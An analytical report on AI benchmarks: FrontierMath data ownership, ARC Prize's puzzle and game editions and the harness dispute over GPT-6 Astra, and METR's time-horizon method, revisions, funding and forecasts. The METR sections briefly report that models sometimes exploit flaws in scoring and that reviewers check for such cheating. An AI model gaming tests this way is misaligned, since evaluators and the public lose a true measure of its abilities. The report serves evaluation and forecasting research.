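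Disclosure warns readers about a conflict of interest, but whether they see unfavourable results depends on who controls publication. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI lets it test any model on FrontierMath and publish the outcome, and it published the 10% for o3. When xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and reported a score of 2% on Tier 4, explaining that technical failures had affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch and Google DeepMind produced their paper jointly, so it is harder to know who would have prevailed in a disagreement. Epoch later launched the index independently.

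The two projects differ most in who controls the data. Anyone who distrusts Google's influence on the index can download the scores, remove a benchmark and recalculate the ranking. FrontierMath's core problems belong to OpenAI, and Epoch needs its written permission to share them with anyone else. OpenAI could study the questions and find errors in them. If Anthropic suspected an error in the answer key for a problem its model had failed, it would need OpenAI's consent to see the question.

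## ARC Prize, a donor-funded benchmark that checks scores itself

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that tests AI models on puzzles that people can solve without training. It owns the puzzles and runs the leading models on them itself, whereas OpenAI owns FrontierMath's core problems. AI researcher François Chollet published the first edition of the test, ARC-AGI, in 2019. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

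### From coloured grids to games

In the first two editions, a puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a very easy invented example, each first grid shows several blue outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. The second grid is the same, except that yellow fills the closed outlines. The new grid has differently shaped outlines in other places, and the test-taker has to produce the whole answer, cell by cell. Each puzzle is meant to have its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

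The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people took on average about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first edition and five minutes to solve one in the second, which requires longer chains of reasoning. The third edition replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In one game, listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, the player has to change the volumes of objects until their levels match set heights.

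ARC Prize scores a model on each level by comparing the number of actions it needs with the median number among people who completed that level. Reasoning between actions isn't counted, so longer reasoning doesn't lower the score.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said at the launch on 25 March, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score means that at least two people beat each game, though many readers would take it to mean that an ordinary person gets full marks. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game code-named bp35.

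OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the official scale. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but ARC Prize's own counts make the estimate plausible. The second edition has a similar gap. According to the project page for *ARC-AGI-2*, at least two people solved each puzzle in the evaluation sets, but the average human score on the public set was 66%. A model can therefore outscore the average person while still well below the line marked "human" on the chart.

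### How ARC Prize verifies a score

Anyone can download the public puzzles and train on them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers. It requires the companies not to keep them, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It reserves a third, fully private set for its contests. Entrants' programs run on Kaggle, a programming competition site, without an internet connection.

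ARC Prize runs models on the semi-private set itself to produce the scores on its Verified Leaderboard. It chooses which models to test and normally requires a commercial service to earn more than $10 million a month. Its theory is that a company with so many customers has less reason to tune its model to one benchmark. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of testing or of the model's release, and sponsors cannot delay them. Three outside academics review the policy but not individual results. Anyone can submit entries to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but most of its scores are self-reported results on public puzzles.

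Outsiders can inspect the testing code and watch replays of the games, but they can't rerun the hidden games. ARC Prize also runs each test only once. On the 100 puzzles in the first edition's semi-private set, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a small lead could be due to chance.

When outsiders apply for verification, ARC Prize compares their public and semi-private scores to detect overfitting. For the games, it accepts a gap of up to 15 points and expects the semi-private score to be higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%). At such low scores, a 15-point margin would detect little overfitting.

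ARC Prize calculates a cost from retail prices and publishes it with every score. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* say that it shows only systems below that limit. The foundation exceeded this cap in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each.

### Three editions, three fresh starts

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. A version that used 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5%, at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

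In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize called o3's result a genuine breakthrough and reported that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped. As with FrontierMath, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December.

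The same article predicted that the next edition might cut o3's score to under 30%, while a smart person would still get over 95%. A year later, the best verified commercial model on the second edition had 37.6%. The third edition started close to zero again:

| Date | Edition | System | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | First | o3 preview, high computing power | 87.5% |
| December 2025 | Second | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
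| March 2026 | Third | Best model at launch | 0.26% |
| July 2026 | Third | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | Third | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | Third | Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness | 81.2% |

Scores fall steadily across the first three rows, although the models improved throughout, because ARC Prize deliberately looks for tasks that current models fail. A new edition's starting score therefore reflects the designers' skill at finding weaknesses as well as the state of AI. A forecaster can draw a trend within an edition but not across two. Epoch AI's method of linking tests through models tested on both would help only a little, because scores near zero contain little information.

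Another possible measure is how long each edition lasted. The first lasted five years and the third less than six months under the more generous of two harnesses, but three editions with different formats are too few to extrapolate from. A designer who has seen two tests beaten may also choose the next one differently.

Even the third edition has changed since its launch. In April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player. It also let a model earn up to 115% on a level, so that one weak level no longer ruled out a perfect total. ARC Prize estimates that the changes added about half a point to scores, which is trivial for a model at 60% but twice the best score at launch.

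The contests provide a steadier series of scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the second edition's private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winning programs are open source and never send the puzzles to an AI company. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available model on four graphics chips, and attributes the result to many small improvements, none decisive on its own.

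Some of the progress on the grid puzzles may come from practice on similar ones. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and no mention of ARC-AGI, yet the model's reasoning included the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. ARC Prize concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, which raises scores even if no hidden puzzle leaks.

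### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra began with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why that model had done so badly. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

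OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs.

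In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games under both conditions. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's own system for keeping reasoning and compacting long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, shown here with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

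| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

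So the 99.9% is a verified score, but a reader who saw only that number would have missed Astra's lower score on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared "the AGI era" based on the 99.9%. The headline understates the model's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with much the same settings, although on the public games, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's score. On the standard harness, where ARC Prize had tested both models, the best score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. A chart that put Sol's 7.8% next to Astra's 99.9% would credit the newer model with improvements that came from the change of harness.

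ARC Prize described Astra as a step change. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected models to need many more actions than people, even after learning to finish the games, and admitted they were wrong. But they wrote that they were "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

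### Whether the adapter should count

The best argument for the adapter is that the standard harness removes a model's earlier reasoning, while a human player remembers why they made the last move. OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning available, and customers use them that way, so a test without it is a poor measure of what the product can do. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. Runs with it cost less at every level of effort, and ARC Prize found that they took less than a third of the time overall.

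If each company brought its own memory system, the leaderboard would no longer compare only the models, but their memory systems too. ARC Prize also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, but it can read the notes a model writes in the standard harness. The organisers believe that a real AGI should be able to solve the games with only those notes.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. They reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) used its own agent system to raise Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from about 30% to 100%. These results show what a model can do with the right software around it, but they can't be compared with a verified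 score on hidden games.

Chollet's distinction is reasonable, and publishing both scores is better than publishing only one. The standard harness is the same for every model, but it favours those that are good at writing notes to themselves. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on it with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%. The adapter scores are a better guide to whether AI can do this kind of task at all, though they are now too close to the maximum to rank the best models. A forecasting question about ARC-AGI-3 has to name the harness, because otherwise it could be resolved either way.

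### Donors, prizes and the cost of testing

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, set up the foundation in 2024. Greg Kamradt is its president. Board members and staff must disclose any interest in a company whose models they test and withdraw from decisions about that company.

A March 2026 copy of ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists Google as the largest donor with a stated amount, at $100,000. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and the economist Tyler Cowen each gave $50,000. The stated gifts total $713,500. Andreessen Horowitz, which also invested in Arena, gave an undisclosed sum. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

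Those gifts are small compared with the prizes. The first contest offered $20,000 in 2020, and ARC Prize offered over $1 million in both 2024 and 2025, then over $2 million in 2026. It pays less when prizes go unclaimed. Faisal reported that the foundation awarded nearly $1 million in 2026, including about $450,000 to one entrant, Yi-Chia Chen, and that no one won the $700,000 grand prize for the games. The stated gifts would not have covered even those awards. Neither the policy nor the donation page gives an annual budget.

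Testing has become expensive too. At retail prices, the twelve Astra runs cost about $358,000, half the value of all the stated gifts. ARC Prize doesn't say in its report who paid. The foundation accepts free computing and API credits from AI companies, and promises to disclose them and to give the companies no control over testing. If testing one model can cost this much, a small non-profit may come to depend on such credits, even though no company has paid for influence over the results.

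Under ARC Prize's policy, sponsors get no special influence over the design of the benchmarks. But according to its donation page, selected donors may join advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and large contributors may be invited to join the board. The two pages are hard to reconcile, though nothing suggests that a donor has used this access to help its own models.

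ARC Prize also benefits from the companies' attention. It presented o3's score at OpenAI's event in 2024 and said it would work with OpenAI and others on future benchmarks. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Kamradt calling it the best model the foundation had tested. *ARC Prize Foundation*, a fundraising page, says that after the o3 test "nearly everyone in tech" had heard of the benchmark. A dramatic record therefore helps both the company that sets it and the non-profit that verifies it, which makes it more valuable that ARC Prize published the 62.7% on the same day as the 99.9%.

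## METR's time horizons, how they are measured, revised and paid for

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert takes. The ratings are in minutes and hours, which most readers will find easier to interpret than 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the method works only while the test includes tasks that the best models often fail, and by early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks.

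### Timing people, testing models and fitting a curve

For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

To time a task, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's value instead.

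Before the main test, staff choose a harness and adjust it on a separate, smaller set of tasks. Each model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and change those results where necessary.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Arena and Epoch AI use, to each model's results:

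P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR uses the values of h and β that best match the results. Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would have a predicted chance of success of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. METR would report a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If β were 0.6, the curve would be shallower, and the 80% horizon would fall to 12 minutes while the 50% horizon stayed at two hours.

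The gap is about that wide for real models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, but an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Both numbers come from one curve with two adjustable values, so the 80% horizon is not measured separately. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limitations that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

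### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their speed does not affect the result. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chances on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

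METR compares models with people it has timed on projects they had never seen before. These people are much like new employees or freelancers, and someone who knew the code could be much faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

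A long task must also be hard to divide up. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Horizons in other fields can be far shorter or longer than in software, though METR found similar exponential trends in several. In some fields the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply it to video understanding, where the time a person needed for a task poorly predicted whether a model would succeed.

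### How version 1.1 changed the trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time horizon measure, using 170 tasks. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the estimates much better than a straight line.

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It wanted more long tasks, and some of the old ones had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. It also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the old and new estimates for the same models:

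| Model | First version, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for the oldest models in the table fell and those for newer ones rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. In a one-year forecast, the horizon now grows by a factor of about 7 instead of 4.6.

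METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance. When it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, some horizons rose and others fell. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this offers limited reassurance because METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. METR still publishes the first version's estimates beside the current ones, so forecasters can see which series they are using.

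### The March correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had applied a penalty on steep curves, called regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so they determine the left side of its curve, and a shallower curve drops from there to 50% at a longer task length. The error therefore made strong models' horizons too long and tended to make weak models' horizons too short.

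Later that month, METR (2026) reported in a note on its modelling assumptions that the correction had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The mistake had therefore made the growth in horizons look somewhat faster than it was.

Finding one error led METR to test its other choices. In one experiment, it changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The standard formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

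METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve. Reasonable methods gave estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most gave less than 12 hours. A simpler version of METR's own method, with the same β for every model, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

### Running out of hard tasks

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval around Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

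METR calculates the interval by drawing random samples of its groups of tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each, then refitting the curve to each sample. For a model with a horizon of one hour, every sample includes plenty of easier and harder tasks, so the 50% point stays in roughly the same place. Opus 4.6 had few harder tasks left, because it had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. A sample can easily leave out most of its failures, leaving little data on where its success rate falls to 50%.

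The estimate then depends heavily on β. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 5.7 hours with a β of 0.8, 10 hours with 0.6, and 16 hours with 0.5. Only results on long tasks can show which value of β is right. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of its longest task and had to be extrapolated.

A handful of tasks can also move the central estimate. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks. METR thinks Opus 4.6 did well on them because it is good at that kind of work, rather than because of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those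 five.

As with Epoch AI's index, overlapping intervals don't mean that METR cannot tell two models apart, because both took the same tasks.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian describe Mythos Preview as the last model on the original chart. The notice was the right response to saturation, but forecasters still lacked a dependable measurement for the strongest models.

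### The November update

METR published its next major update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

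The newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Both figures fit the earlier trend. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was available. This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere between 5 and 66 hours.

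The new doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two that version 1.1 gave, which were 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. The result depends on which models and tasks are included, so the new figure doesn't show that progress has sped up or slowed down either.

The best models are more likely to fail at longer tasks, but those tasks are harder to time. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore take only 10, and the longest estimates in any set are the most likely to be too high.

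The update also tests models' judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to stay hard to establish, so for now the doubling time describes work that a program or a clear rule can check.

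### Two outside reanalyses

In METR's formula, a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption using 26 models' results on the 228 tasks in version 1.1. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from all the models' results, then related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve called a spline.

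Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch may help explain why version 1.1 cut one GPT-4 estimate by more than half. If a model does about equally well on tasks of 3 minutes and 20 minutes, different results on a few tasks can move its 50% point a long way.

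Nguyen and Fithian tested the new method on tasks held back from the fitting, and it predicted success better than the shared-β version of METR's method on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, the result matched METR's published chart almost exactly. So METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of hours, at least for the older models. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, but they warned that difficulty might again rise unusually slowly or quickly for tasks longer than 30 hours, and some of METR's November tasks are that long.

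A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), appeared on 29 November. It examined the human times, which METR treats as exact although some come from only one or two people and others were not measured at all. Including that uncertainty widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

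The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, and the time between doublings would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people. The public data cannot rule this out, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test it.

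Known errors also bias individual horizons in both directions. METR discards failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's March note estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. The claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon is therefore much less certain than the claim that horizons have doubled every few months.

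A steady doubling time in the past doesn't establish how time horizons will grow in the future. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four growth curves fitted the version 1.1 data about equally well but diverged sharply when extended beyond it.

### What outsiders can inspect

Moss, ErnestScribbler and the two statisticians could do this work because METR publishes its analysis code and the result of each attempt. It also keeps a dated log of new models and corrections. This makes the time horizons easier to check than FrontierMath, although most tasks in both are secret. METR has published the instructions and solutions for only 34 of its 228 tasks, to limit contamination.

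An outsider can therefore recalculate any horizon but usually can't tell whether a task is faulty, whether its time estimate is sensible or whether METR was right to treat a run as cheating. Decisions about cheating matter more as models get better at finding loopholes.

METR also warns that its list is not a "complete record of the most capable models". After the May notice, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. It typically takes METR at least one or two weeks to prepare and run a test, repair failures and check for cheating, and it gives priority to models whose results will help assess the risks of AI acting on its own. To test a model with public weights, METR also needs a hosting company that will run it reliably and not retain the private tasks.

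METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. This policy guards against METR hiding an unwelcome result, but a model that is hard to measure can stay off the chart indefinitely. In 2026 these were often the strongest models, so a gap in the chart is not evidence that progress has paused.

### Donors, companies and the cost of human time

Timing people on tasks is an expensive part of METR's method. Four attempts at an eight-hour task take up to 32 hours of skilled work. At that rate, timing people on the 26 long tasks whose completion times METR had only estimated would take at least 832 hours, and many attempts would probably fail. For a task that takes a working week, four attempts would take a month of one professional's time. This is probably why METR relies on estimates for long tasks, where its measurements are weakest.

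Donations pay for most of METR's work, and METR describes a technical assistance contract as a small part of its income. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the grant along with funding for parallel work at RAND, a research institute. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (which also supports ARC Prize), people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. The donor list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR could easily replace its largest donor.

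METR does not accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written on the Effective Altruism Forum, as elizabethbarnes, that METR was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule removes a conflict of interest, but it also excludes well-paid donors who follow the subject closely. Barnes also wrote that money was already limiting METR's recruitment, because AI companies were offering researchers rapidly rising pay.

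METR does accept free access to models from the companies. In the same post, Barnes listed free access for evaluations as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, and added that several companies also gave it free access for other research. Such access can be worth a lot to a non-profit, as the cost of ARC Prize's tests showed. If a company withdrew it, METR could still pay to use the company's public models, but it would need the company's cooperation to test unreleased ones.

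METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can ask for in return for access. Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but had the right to redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot rework the assessment as they have the time horizons.

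## How forecasters and the press have used METR's graph

METR's graph appeals to forecasters because one line of arithmetic turns it into a prediction. If the leading model's horizon is h₀ today and horizons double every d months, then after m months the leading horizon will be:

h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

Claude Opus 4.5 held the record in late 2025, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, the example used in the introduction to a podcast episode, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The forecast for twelve months later depends on which of METR's doubling times goes into the formula:

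| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 12 months | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | ×3.3 | 16 hours |
| 5.42 months | Models since 2023, first version | ×4.6 | 22 hours |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, version 1.1 | ×6.9 | 33 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | ×10.1 | 49 hours |

A forecaster who uses a doubling time of seven months assumes that the faster growth since 2024 was temporary or due to chance, while one who uses 3.6 months assumes that whatever caused it will last. One possible cause is that companies spent a larger share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but they can't keep raising that share forever.

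Every row also assumes that METR got the starting point right and that companies keep releasing their best models. An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time, which compounds. Version 1.1 puts Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, which raises each forecast by only about a tenth. Forecasts using the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of three after one year and by more than nine after two, when they are 52 and 491 hours.

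*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extended two time-horizon trends, while admitting that this was irresponsible. At the recent rate at the time, a doubling every four months, AI would manage a month of software work (167 hours) by the end of 2027. At the long-run rate, it would do so by the end of 2029. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months would bring the horizon to 167 hours in spring 2027.

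### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the record time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up recently.

Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, one doubling short of her median forecast with ten months left. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, given the wide interval around it. But Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, and doubted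 that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure it.

METR's November update suggests the answer is between her two guesses. According to the report that Faisal relayed, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, or 40 hours, which is the top of her January range. If the record doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December and 100 in late January. This comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since January, and the human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates.

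Most of the error in Cotra's January forecast came from staying close to the long-run rate. A forecaster using version 1.1, which METR released the same month, would have predicted a time horizon of 33 hours by November.

Cotra also questioned whether the measure is still meaningful for tasks longer than a week or two. People can split a month-long project among themselves, and almost always split one that takes years, but they can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job because each step depends on the one before. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the tasks. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

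A forecast of a 1,000-hour horizon is hard to interpret. In its January note on limitations, METR pointed out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. It also said that different reasonable choices of long tasks could produce quite different trends. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to complete it.

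### How the AI Futures Project uses the graph

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's measurements in a larger model to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Forecasters choose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. The model then predicts when a company will have that much.

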